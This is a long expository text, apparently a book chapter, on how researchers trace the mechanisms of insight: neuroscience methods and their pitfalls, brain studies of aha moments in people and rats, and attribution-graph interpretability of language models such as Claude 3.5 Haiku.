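In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a simulated chip running three video games. They first removed transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of 1,565 others made no difference. The remaining 385 mattered for only some games. A researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that it has "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but these transistors carry out simple operations that the game needs.

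Recording single transistors was also misleading. Some switched on most often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, much as neurons in the visual system respond to particular sights, but none of the five examples that Jonas and Kording presented had a direct role in setting the brightness. Averaging activity across whole regions, as fMRI does, produced rhythms that looked like brain waves but were by-products of the computation.

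Other methods did better. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers, where the chip stores numbers, affect the accumulator, where it collects results, but it missed the reverse influence in *Pitfall*. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few patterns picked out the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing. These are real parts of how the chip works, but no method recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and calculating.

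Jonas and Kording accept that brains evolved, rather than being designed by a small team as the chip was, and that a typical neuron has thousands of inputs, compared with a transistor's three terminals. But they argue that many of the differences between the two should make the chip easier to understand, since it is smaller, has only one type of transistor and is deterministic. The games were a poor choice of behaviour to study, because each one uses most of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording might have learned more by removing transistors from a chip that repeated a single operation, such as addition.

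A stronger objection is that good neuroscientists test hypotheses rather than applying every available method and hoping for a pattern. Kim and colleagues started from rival theories of the fly's brain that predicted different results, and chose experiments to distinguish them. Jonas and Kording allow that someone who already understood binary numbers might find an adding circuit on the chip. Their test is therefore a better argument against collecting data without a hypothesis than against neuroscience in general. But it is still a problem for explaining creative thought, because nobody has a theory of it as precise as the ring attractor.

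### When silencing neurons misleads

Even an experiment designed to test a hypothesis can give the wrong answer about what a brain region does, as the zebra finches mentioned earlier show. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), Otchy, Wolff and colleagues injected a drug that silences neurons into the song region Nif of five adult birds. Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of song. The birds soon sang again, but their songs had broken down into something like a young bird's babbling. This suggests that Nif helps to produce the song.

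In five other birds, the team destroyed Nif permanently. These birds did not sing for two days, and when they resumed, their songs were almost the same as before. They had not relearned the songs, since they had had no chance to practise.

To see what had happened in between, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. Activity in HVC collapsed and then recovered over several hours, and the song was back to normal by the second day. Based on a computer model, they suggest that HVC neurons that lose their usual input gradually become easier to excite, which would restore the song. HVC needed the input to keep working normally, but the song did not depend on any information the input carried.

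The researchers found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the rats' timing, but when the researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, ten days afterwards it performed as well as it had before the silencing.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a region does nothing because silencing it has a weak effect. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, silenced a region of the parietal cortex that takes part in decisions about what an animal sees. This biased the decisions, but the bias soon faded while the region was still silent, perhaps because other circuits took over.

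The conclusion about the mouse's plan is less vulnerable to these problems because it rests on neural recordings as well as behaviour. Li's team recorded the silenced side and saw the activity for the correct lick return. A general disturbance could have erased the plan, but it wouldn't explain how the mouse's brain recovered the correct one.

### What can be recorded in people

Researchers can do much less with human brains. Even the finest probes surgeons have placed in patients' brains record only a few hundred neurons at a time, fewer than one in a hundred million, and only for as long as the medical procedure allows.

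Experimenters also cannot engineer a volunteer's neurons so that a laser can switch on a chosen group, as Kim and colleagues did in flies. They can disturb a patch of cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull, but the patch contains millions of neurons. The disturbance is also sudden and temporary, like the drug's effect in the zebra finches. *Methods matter*, a guide for researchers who study people, warns that temporary and permanent damage have given different results even in the circuits that control primates' eye movements, which are among the best understood in the brain.

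Current methods cannot map the wiring of a living person's brain, because the tissue has to be sliced. The largest piece of human cortex mapped this way is about a cubic millimetre. Surgeons had removed it to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. The map, published in 2024, contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but it cannot show what those cells did while the patient was thinking.

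One way around these limits is to build a model from animal recordings and test its predictions on human behaviour. Tschiersch, Umakantha and colleagues (2026), in *Redundant prefrontal hemispheres adapt storage strategy to working memory demands*, recorded from both sides of the prefrontal cortex in three monkeys that had to remember where a spot had appeared. Activity on either side predicted the monkeys' errors equally well, which suggests that both sides held the memory, much as in the mouse. In their simulations, keeping two copies made memory more precise when there was little to remember. When there was more, the weak connection between the sides let each store different items. Data from people remembering several items fitted this pattern. This makes it more likely that human brains are organised similarly, but a different circuit could produce the same behaviour.

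Because of these limits, researchers studying insight can tell roughly where and when activity changes as someone solves a puzzle, and sometimes whether disturbing a region affects the solution. They cannot yet identify the neurons that represent the problem before and after the change, or trace how activity shifts from one group to the other.

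## How far researchers can trace what a language model does

Researchers can inspect a language model far more closely than a human brain. By late 2026 they had traced the main steps in how models produce some single words, such as the answer to a short factual question. Longer stretches of reasoning are much harder to trace, and even the best explanations leave out much of the computation.

### From text to the next word

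Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and turns these into the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its possible meanings.

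The vectors pass through a series of layers, each with two main parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions in the text. It consists of several attention heads, each of which scores how relevant the earlier positions are to the current one, then copies information from them in proportion to the scores. "Bat" could mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but if "baseball" came earlier, attention can shift the vector for "bat" towards the sport. The second, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, is a block of simple units that processes the vector at each position separately.

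Each part adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Later layers can therefore use anything that earlier layers added. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

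### Splitting activations into features

Researchers usually can't interpret a network by finding out what each unit responds to, because most units respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the same is true of attention heads and of many neurons in brains.

A popular explanation for why one unit responds to several things is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has units. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network could therefore give each feature its own direction, with a little interference between features, and each unit would contribute to many of them. Superposition is still a hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez,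 Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a survey of the field, cites work showing that units can respond to several things even when there are enough units for every feature.

To find the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the activations of the first. It approximates each vector of activations *h* as a weighted sum of directions:

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

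Each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *z* is how active that feature is. There are usually several times as many features as numbers in *h*. Training reduces the error of the approximation plus a penalty that grows with the sum of the *z*'s, so nearly all the *z*'s are zero for any given input. A person or another language model then names each feature based on the passages in which it is most active.

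The names researchers give features can be wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature they first took to mean "the sum ends in 5". It actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Features can also have gaps. One that seems to mean "starts with S" may stay inactive for "short" because a more specific feature for that word activates instead.

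A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. A transcoder comes closer to describing the computation, because it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input using sparse features. Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature takes its input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

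### Building an attribution graph

Researchers next replace the MLPs with the transcoder's features. The resulting "replacement model" is made of parts that people can often name, but it does not behave exactly like the original. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes this full replacement from a local one, which researchers build for a single prompt. They add back whatever the features did not reproduce and fix the attention scores at their values from the original run, so the local version gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

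With the attention scores fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of *s* on *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The total input to a feature is the sum of the influences on it. An attribution graph shows these influences as arrows from the tokens of the prompt, through the features, to the next token. Parts of the model's computation that the features do not reproduce appear as "error nodes", which affect other nodes but are unexplained. A full graph can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then manually group features with similar meanings.

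The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement might reach the same output in a different way. To test it, researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### A question in two steps

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or used a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

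The graph showed both routes. In one, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together these led to "Austin". The other route was a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They also found California features by running the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they turned off the Texas features and turned on the California features on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

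This largely answers the five questions for a mechanistic claim, except the question of what stays the same in other cases. The Oakland prompt produced a graph of the same form, but Lindsey and colleagues do not guarantee that the mechanism operates beyond the examples they studied.

An attribution graph explains only why a model produced one word after one prompt, whereas the mouse experiments explained a kind of event. Researchers need many graphs to explain how the model handles a kind of question.

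Several groups have since built their own versions of the method. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, these versions work on models that anyone can download, such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, so researchers no longer need access to Anthropic's models to use the method.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example is one of these successes, but they think even that graph captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Other published examples are also successes, so they give too favourable an impression of the method.

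One reason for the failures is that the replacement only roughly copies the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested the full replacement for an 18-layer research model on prompts where the original model's top choice was correct but less than 80% certain. The two models agreed on the most likely next token only 50% of the time. The features' average error in reproducing the MLP outputs was about 11.5% for this model and 21.7% for Haiku. When someone asked Haiku for malicious code in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

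The local replacement is built to match the original's output, but it can still respond differently when researchers change something inside it. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two models responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but that the differences grew considerably over later layers. A cross-layer transcoder can also merge steps. When the 18-layer model was asked to complete an analogy between cities and countries, its features for Copenhagen and Denmark seemed to strengthen each other over several layers. Separate transcoders for each layer showed this exchange, but the cross-layer transcoder reduced it to a single early step. Such a graph could therefore mislead researchers about the order in which an idea took shape.

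Attention is a bigger gap. The method takes the attention scores as given, which hides one of the best-understood mechanisms in language models. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model is likely to continue with "Sally". Researchers have worked out how this happens in small transformers with two layers of attention and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Sally" also records that "Aunt" came just before. At the second "Aunt", a head in the second layer, called an induction head, uses this information to give that position a high attention score and raises the probability of "Sally". Haiku's attribution graph for the same sentence shows only that the first "Sally" led to the second.

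Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, differing only in their random starting values, often share fewer than 50% of their features. Common features with clear meanings tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. This makes creativity harder to study, since an unusual idea may well depend on rare features. A claim about a particular feature is more convincing if the feature appears in several training runs and altering it changes the model's behaviour.

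The hydra effect also complicates interventions. When researchers remove one part of a model, later parts can make up for some of the loss. The zebra finches' brains took hours to compensate for damage, but a language model can do so within a single run, without any change to its weights. Here too, removing a part may have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour, and that few are small as well as necessary and sufficient for it.

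Finally, most methods explain one token at a time. Lindsey and colleagues say an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph. At that rate, a reasoning trace of 10,000 tokens would take one person five to ten years of full-time work. Even then, each graph would explain only the next token, taking the earlier text as given. To explain how the model behind the Erdős disproof came to consider number fields, researchers would have to connect the graph for those words to the computations behind hundreds or thousands of earlier tokens. Barez and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem, though they regard the field's difficulties as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Other researchers argue that a full explanation is impossible.

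### Complete explanations or useful ones

Researchers disagree about how complete an explanation to aim for. Barez and colleagues call the two main approaches ambitious and pragmatic interpretability. Ambitious researchers want to understand the whole mechanism, while pragmatic researchers choose a practical problem, such as detecting deception, and look for whatever internal evidence helps solve it.

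Ameisen and colleagues state the ambitious aim most clearly. Their "North Star" is a description of a model that holds for all inputs and in which people can understand every part and connection. They admit that their graphs, which each cover one prompt, fall short. One argument for the aim is that tests of behaviour can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Another is that networks may use mechanisms nobody would think to look for. Lindsey and colleagues say that many of their findings surprised them, including evidence that Haiku picks a rhyme word before writing the line.

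Some researchers try to make the ambitious aim easier by training simpler networks. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Gao and colleagues forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, which left a much smaller circuit for each task. The constraint makes a model less capable for its size, and the researchers have struggled to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The largest language models have many thousands of times more weights.

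Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind turned to the pragmatic approach in 2025. One argument for it is that simple tools often work better. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to detect one concept in a model's activations. Barez and colleagues report that probes have beaten sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts, although a probe can find only concepts that researchers have thought to look for. Understanding a mechanism also does not guarantee control over it, since an intervention that works in one setting may fail in another.

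Sharkey and colleagues' review defines understanding in a way that allows for both complete and partial explanations. By its definition, researchers understand a network's decisions if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Predicting behaviour on any input would require something close to a complete explanation, but a partial one can be enough for a practical goal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that a theory of how networks learn should leave out detail for the sake of insight, because a map as large as the world would be of little use.

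A partial explanation could be enough for a new idea too. Many of the features active in any run represent routine information, such as that the text is about mathematics, and researchers could learn why a model turned to number fields without explaining all of them. But if they leave most of the computation unexplained, they have to show that the idea did not come from that part. In the Dallas example, swapping Texas for California provided strong evidence of this kind, because the answer changed to the one the graph predicted. The researchers could run that test because they knew which answer to expect, but a similar test is harder to design for an idea that nobody has had before.

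## What happens in the brain at a moment of insight

Brain activity changes measurably in the last second or two before a person reports an insight. Researchers have linked some of these changes to the "aha" feeling and to better memory for the solution. But no experiment on people has traced how a brain arrives at the right solution, though experiments on rats learning simple rules have come closer.

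### Solvers cannot tell that they are close

Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, found the contrast described earlier, in which warmth ratings climb gradually for algebra but not for insight puzzles. Their students gave a rating every 15 seconds while working on school algebra or on classic puzzles such as the four trees and the 27 animals. The pattern had many exceptions, and the average rank correlation between problem type and how steeply the ratings rose was only about 0.35. A correlation of 1 would mean that a student's ratings rose more steeply for every algebra problem than for any insight puzzle.

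The students also ranked five problems of each type in advance by how likely they were to solve them. These rankings had a correlation of 0.40 with the results for algebra, but only 0.08 for the insight puzzles, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The whole group's success rate predicted which insight puzzles a student would solve much better, with a correlation of 0.77. So some puzzles were reliably harder than others, but the students could not tell which. They were also overconfident, expecting to solve 59% of the insight puzzles but solving only 34%.

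Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining an insight problem as one for which a person's warmth ratings stay flat until the end. This defines insight by what the solver feels. Flat ratings could mean that the solution forms all at once, or that it forms gradually without the solver noticing. Ratings alone cannot show which is true, so researchers turned to brain recordings.

### Word puzzles and the right temporal lobe

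In one kind of word puzzle, people see three words, such as *pine*, *crab* and *sauce*, and look for a fourth that goes with each of them. Here the answer is *apple*, which makes *pineapple*, *crab apple* and *applesauce*. Some people see it suddenly, and others find it by trying one word after another. Jung-Beeman, Bowden and colleagues used 124 of these puzzles in *Neural Activity When People Solve Verbal Problems with Insight* (2004). Participants pressed a button when they had an answer, said the word, and then reported whether it had come with a feeling of insight. Slightly more than half of their solutions had. Solutions with and without insight took about the same time, so a difference in brain activity between them was unlikely to reflect difficulty.

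The fMRI experiment produced usable data from 13 people. A region near the front of the right temporal lobe, the anterior superior temporal gyrus, responded more strongly when a solution came with insight, while the matching region on the left did not. The difference was only about 0.3% of the signal at its peak, but 12 of the 13 people showed it. The right-hand region had also responded when people first read the three words, so it was probably not just reacting to the pleasure of solving the puzzle.

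Jung-Beeman and colleagues then used EEG with 19 other people to time the activity. About 0.3 seconds before the button press, a burst of fast "gamma" waves, at roughly 40 cycles per second, began over the right temporal lobe. Before that, from about 1.4 to 0.4 seconds before the press, slower "alpha" waves had strengthened over the back of the right hemisphere. Alpha waves tend to strengthen where the cortex is idle or inhibited. The researchers had not predicted the change in alpha waves, but they suggested that the brain was briefly reducing visual input, which would allow a weak idea to gain strength.

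To explain how the brain might find the answer, they also proposed that language areas in the left hemisphere activate a few meanings closely related to a word, while those in the right weakly activate many, including remote ones. *Apple* is not the first word that *crab* brings to mind, but it would receive a little activation from each of the three words, and these small amounts could add up in the right hemisphere. The answer would become conscious when this activation grew strong enough or when more obvious but wrong associations faded. Earlier experiments gave the theory some support. People who had not yet solved a puzzle read its solution faster than an unrelated word, especially when the solution appeared in the left half of the visual field, which the right hemisphere processes.

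This is a sketch of a mechanism, with parts and activities, but the scanner and electrodes detected only increased activity in a region, not whether it represented *apple* or any other particular word. Participants also needed time to press the button after becoming aware of the answer. Jung-Beeman and colleagues interpret the gamma burst as the moment when the answer became conscious. If so, the brain must have found it earlier.

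They considered their evidence for the right temporal region conclusive, but later results were less clear. In *Deconstructing Insight*, Sandkühler and Bhattacharya (2008) used similar puzzles and also found strong gamma activity, but it was further back, over the parietal and occipital lobes, and began as early as 1.5 seconds before the response. They found no alpha burst, which they attributed to processing the recordings differently and comparing the most and least sudden solutions instead of solutions with and without an aha. Restructuring, unlike suddenness, was accompanied by weaker alpha waves over the right prefrontal cortex.

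*A review of EEG, ERP, and neuroimaging studies of creativity and insight* (2010) covered 72 experiments and called the data "deeply self-contradictory". So researchers had not agreed even on which parts of the brain to study for insight, the first of the five questions for a mechanistic claim.

### A picture that suddenly makes sense

Neuroscientists know more about where the brain represents an object's shape than about where it represents a possible answer to a word puzzle. *Insight predicts subsequent memory via cortical representational change and hippocampal activity* (Becker, Sommer and Cabeza, 2025) therefore used Mooney images. These are pictures reduced to patches of pure black and white, so that a dog or a snail looks at first like meaningless blotches. Once a viewer groups the patches correctly, the object appears, often suddenly.

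The team scanned 31 people while each looked at 120 Mooney images for ten seconds apiece. People pressed a button when they recognised the object, then rated from 1 to 4 how suddenly the solution had come, how pleasant it felt and how certain they were of it. The team added the three ratings to measure insight. People could not type in the scanner, so they identified the object by choosing its category, such as "mammal", from four options. Adjusted for guessing, their accuracy was about 43%. About 65% of the correct solutions had high insight ratings, but so did about 40% of the wrong ones.

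To measure representational change, Becker and colleagues took the pattern of activity across a brain region half a second after the image appeared and compared it with the pattern at the button press:

pattern change = 1 − *r*

Here *r* is the correlation between the two patterns, so the change is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge. Becker and colleagues measured this change in six regions of the visual system that help to recognise objects. In two of them, the inferior lateral occipital complex and the posterior fusiform gyrus, the pattern changed more when people gave higher insight ratings. The effects were tiny, as an insight rating one standard deviation higher went with a pattern change only 0.02 standard deviations larger in one region and 0.01 in the other. The remaining four regions showed no such effect.

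A pattern can change for many reasons, such as a shift of attention, so the team also tested whether the new pattern fitted the object. They measured how similar the brain's responses to different images were, then compared these similarities with those calculated from two artificial neural networks, AlexNet, trained on photographs, and Word2Vec, trained on text. If the visual cortex has come to represent a snail as an animal, for example, it should respond to the snail more as it does to a spider than as it does to a doorknob. In both regions, the match with each network improved from before the solution to after it, and improved more when insight was stronger, with effects between 0.05 and 0.07.

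This is some of the best evidence that representational change accompanies the feeling of insight, because it doesn't depend on people's reports of how much they restructured the problem. But decoding does not show that the brain used this information to reach the solution.

The "before" and "after" measurements are also hard to separate, because the fMRI signal lags by several seconds and high-insight solutions typically took only 2.7 seconds, compared with 5.1 seconds for the others. Becker and colleagues controlled for solution time and still found the effects, but they say it remains unclear whether the change is abrupt or only feels that way.

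Higher insight ratings also went with more activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and in the front part of the hippocampus, which is involved in memory. These effects, 0.18 and 0.13, were much larger than the changes in visual patterns. When the team analysed the three ratings separately, certainty explained most of the activity, pleasure explained a little more in the amygdala, and suddenness explained nothing more. This activity therefore seems to be tied mainly to how confident people felt.

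Tik, Sladky and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra‐high‐field fMRI insights on insight*, used a more powerful scanner to test whether the brain's dopamine reward system is involved in insight. *Illumination Onset*, a 2026 theory paper by the creativity researcher Kyung Hee Kim, reports that stronger aha moments come with more activity in two parts of that system, the nucleus accumbens and the ventral tegmental area. This helps explain why insight feels good, but a reward that follows a solution cannot explain how the person found it.

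The amygdala and hippocampus might nevertheless do more than react. In Becker and colleagues' study, activity in both regions was more closely coordinated with activity in the visual regions when insight was high, but the measurements could not show which region influenced which. Recognising the object might trigger the emotional response and the storing of a memory. Alternatively, the hippocampus might help to find the solution by retrieving a memory of a cat, which then helps the visual cortex to group the patches into a cat.

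About five days later, the participants took an online memory test that mixed the old images with 60 new ones. Their odds of remembering an object were about twice as high if they had recognised it with high insight as with low insight. Larger changes in visual patterns and stronger activity in the front of the hippocampus predicted better memory, particularly for high-insight solutions. The evidence for this link is uneven, because one of the two network comparisons did not show it and people forgot too few of their high-insight solutions to allow much comparison.

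According to Quanta Magazine's *How Your Brain Creates ‘Aha’ Moments and Why They Stick* (2025), Becker became interested in insight after reading the historian Thomas Kuhn on ideas that transform an entire science. Recognising a snail in three seconds may not involve the same process as producing such ideas. Becker and colleagues found that people who reported more insight with the images also reported more with anagrams (correlation 0.63). The two tasks may share a process, or some people may simply give higher ratings. The researchers say that more complex creative tasks need separate study.

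### The two seconds before an aha

Most of these experiments measure time backwards from a button press. Kim (2026), in *Illumination Onset*, points out that people press the button after the idea has already become conscious. Recordings aligned to the press may therefore mix brain activity from the lead-up to the idea, the moment it becomes conscious, the person's growing confidence and their preparation to move a finger.

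Kim's paper also describes a study of story comprehension in which patterns of brain activity shifted about two seconds before people reported an aha. The reorganisation may therefore begin before people can report it. But people may have spent some of those two seconds noticing that the story now made sense and deciding to respond. The shift also does not show that the new pattern represents the new interpretation.

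Becker's later work with Mooney images gives a similar figure. *Neural mechanisms of insight*, a conference poster by Becker, Davis and Cabeza (2026), reports that activity patterns in the cortex began to change about two seconds before the response and matched the object more closely over the same period. People's pupils also widened, which is a sign of arousal. A two-second change is fast but not instantaneous, which would fit Ohlsson's conjecture that solutions only seem to arrive complete.

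The same poster reports an experiment on what causes the feeling of aha, in which online participants watched degraded images become clear. The images either cleared gradually or stayed obscure for longer and then cleared quickly. The same images produced stronger ahas when they cleared quickly. Since the experimenters controlled the timing, this is good evidence that a steep gain in information causes a stronger feeling of aha. The experiment doesn't show how people find a solution by themselves, because the images revealed the answer as they cleared.

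### Stimulating the brain

Researchers have to intervene in a brain region to show that it helps produce insight. In healthy volunteers, they usually do this by passing a weak electric current through the scalp, which slightly alters activity across a wide area of cortex.

Salvi, Beeman and colleagues (2020), in *TDCS to the right anterior temporal lobe facilitates insight problem-solving*, report that a steady current over the region highlighted by the 2004 experiments helped people solve problems by insight. However, *Anodal transcranial direct current stimulation of the right anterior temporal lobe* reports that similar stimulation had no significant effect on verbal insight. The second result does not rule out an effect, but together the two studies leave the region's role uncertain.

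Researchers have also imitated the gamma burst with a current that alternates at the same frequency. In *Gamma tACS over the temporal lobe increases the occurrence of Eureka! moments*, people were more accurate on a verbal insight task while this current stimulated their right temporal lobe. This suggests that gamma activity may contribute to solutions and not just accompany them. But gamma activity increased over both temporal lobes after the stimulation, so the improvement may not have come from the right lobe. Disturbing a region can also change behaviour even if that region only helps other regions work normally, as the zebra finches show.

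*Causal role of the angular gyrus in insight-driven memory reconfiguration* examines how memories change after an insight. Participants watched scenes from the computer game *The Sims 3*, some of which belonged to the same story, and discovered the link by either observing or imagining it. The study concludes that the angular gyrus, a region of the parietal lobe, has a causal role in reorganising memories of the linked scenes. The experimenters had decided in advance which scenes belonged together, so we can learn more from the task about how the brain absorbs a new connection than about how it finds one.

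These studies provide the only direct evidence in people that changing activity in a region changes insight or its effects. But the stimulation was far too coarse to make someone think of a particular word, such as *apple*, the way Lindsey and colleagues changed Haiku's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

### Abrupt switches in rats

Scalp recordings also reveal little about the content of an insight. Dere (2024), in *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, argues that waves strong enough to detect through the skull involve too many neurons acting together to represent anything specific. Dere thinks the waves are more likely to reflect a general state that allows small local circuits to represent specific content. Observing those circuits requires electrodes inside the brain, which researchers can use far more freely in animals than in people. Rats cannot report an insight,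 so researchers look for sudden improvements in their performance.

*Abrupt changes in the patterns and complexity of anterior cingulate cortex activity* (Caracheo, Emberly and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2010 experiment in which Daniel Durstewitz and colleagues recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of rats. The rats learned a rule for earning a reward, and after many trials the experimenters changed it without warning. The rats then had to try alternatives until they found the new rule. At about the time a rat switched to the new rule, the pattern of activity across the recorded neurons shifted abruptly.

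This shows that a change inside the brain can be as sudden as the change in behaviour. However, such shifts also occur without discovery. Caracheo and colleagues recorded 160 prefrontal neurons in five rats that explored an empty box for 15 minutes before food pellets began to drop into it. The activity switched abruptly when the food arrived, with some neurons starting or stopping almost completely, although the rats had no rule to work out. The shift in Durstewitz's rats might therefore reflect a change in what they were doing rather than the process of finding the rule.

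Maggi, Peyrache and Humphries (2018), in *An ensemble code in medial prefrontal cortex links prior events to outcomes*, looked for activity that came before the switch. They analysed recordings from four rats in a Y-shaped maze. The current rule determined whether the reward was in the right arm, the left arm, the lit arm or the unlit arm. In ten of the 50 sessions, a rat's performance jumped as it learned a new rule.

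Maggi and colleagues studied the period after each choice, when the rat walked back to the start. In the ten learning sessions, a similar pattern of joint activity tended to return after rewarded choices but not after errors. It appeared shortly before the jump in performance and faded soon afterwards. It did not return reliably in other sessions, including those when the experimenters changed the rule. The researchers could also decode several features of the previous trial from this activity. They propose that a reward marks the events just before it as worth remembering, which helps the rat work out which of them matters.

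This is a proposal about how a brain finds the right rule, and the activity appears at the right time, but the evidence comes only from recordings. Experimenters could test the proposal by silencing these neurons during the walk back and checking whether the rats still learn the rule.

### One hypothesis after another

A sudden improvement can also come from an ordinary search. Bähner, Popov and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species*, placed rats in a box with two levers, each with a lamp and a loudspeaker above it. On each trial, the rat saw a light, heard a sound and pressed one of the levers. One of eight rules determined which lever gave a reward:

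- follow the light, or avoid it
- follow the sound, or avoid it
- always go left, or always go right
- alternate between the levers
- repeat a choice that earned a reward, and switch after one that did not

Most of a rat's improvement typically happened within a single trial. The positions of the light and the sound, the rat's last choice and the outcome of that choice can combine in 2⁴ = 16 ways, and a rat that had to learn the best response to each combination separately should improve gradually.

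Bähner and colleagues' explanation is that the rats test one simple rule at a time. They wrote a program to find runs of trials in which a rat's choices fitted one rule better than chance and better than any other rule. While learning a single rule, the rats typically tried seven of the eight rules and kept to each for about 14 trials. Another group of rats behaved the same way even though their rewards were random.

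Such a program might find rules in any series of choices, and it did find some in simulated random choices, but significantly fewer than in the rats' behaviour. About 36% of the rats' trials fitted no rule. Rats learned sooner if they tried the correct rule early and did not keep abandoning it or returning to rules that had failed. These factors, together with which rule was correct, accounted for about 80% of the variation in when the rats learned.

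The rats' head movements were further evidence of sudden shifts in attention. When a rat began to follow the sound, for instance, it abruptly started turning its head towards the sound at the beginning of each trial. Bähner and colleagues built these shifts into computer models of learning. Sudden jumps appeared only in models where attention to one feature influenced the rat's choice. In the model that best fitted every rat, attention influenced both choice and learning.

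This is representational change on a small scale, since the lights and sounds are the same but a different one now matters to the rat. It also shows how a search can produce a sudden success. The rat searches like the thief who tries every combination of a padlock, except that with each new attempt it changes what it pays attention to. Artificial networks can also improve suddenly, even when training changes their weights only gradually.

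Bähner and colleagues found that people tested hypotheses in the same way as rats. In both species, they could decode information about the current hypothesis from activity in the prefrontal cortex, which they recorded with electrodes in rats and with magnetic sensors outside the head in people. This similarity partly answers the question of what stays the same in other cases. But decoding does not show whether the prefrontal activity controls the choice, or which neurons generate the next hypothesis.

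Of these studies, this one most fully explains why a solver arrived at the right solution. The correct rule was among the few the rats were inclined to try, and rewards led them to keep it. In Marr's terms, this is an explanation at the algorithmic level, and the circuit is still largely unknown. The explanation depends on a short list of possible rules and on feedback after every choice. Someone working on the puzzle of the four trees may also test one hypothesis after another, but nothing rewards a partly correct attempt, and they have to think of using a hill before they can test it.

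## How gradual learning can produce a sudden solution

Gradual learning can produce a sudden solution without a special mechanism. Training changes an artificial network's weights in small steps, but its performance can stay flat for a long time and then jump. Researchers can fully explain some of these jumps in very simple networks, and one team has compared them with sudden discoveries by people doing the same task. It is much less certain that the explanation applies to someone who solves a puzzle in a few minutes.

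### Two weights that multiply

The simplest network that learns this way multiplies its input by one weight and the result by another. The strength of the association it has learned, *a*, is the product of the two weights. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error, but also in proportion to the other weight. If both weights are tiny, each therefore holds the other back. If they start out equal, the strength follows the equation

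d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)/*T*

where *s* is the final strength and *T* sets the time scale. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived this equation for networks whose units simply add up their inputs. Growth is slow at first because *a* is small, fastest in the middle, and slow again at the end because little error remains.

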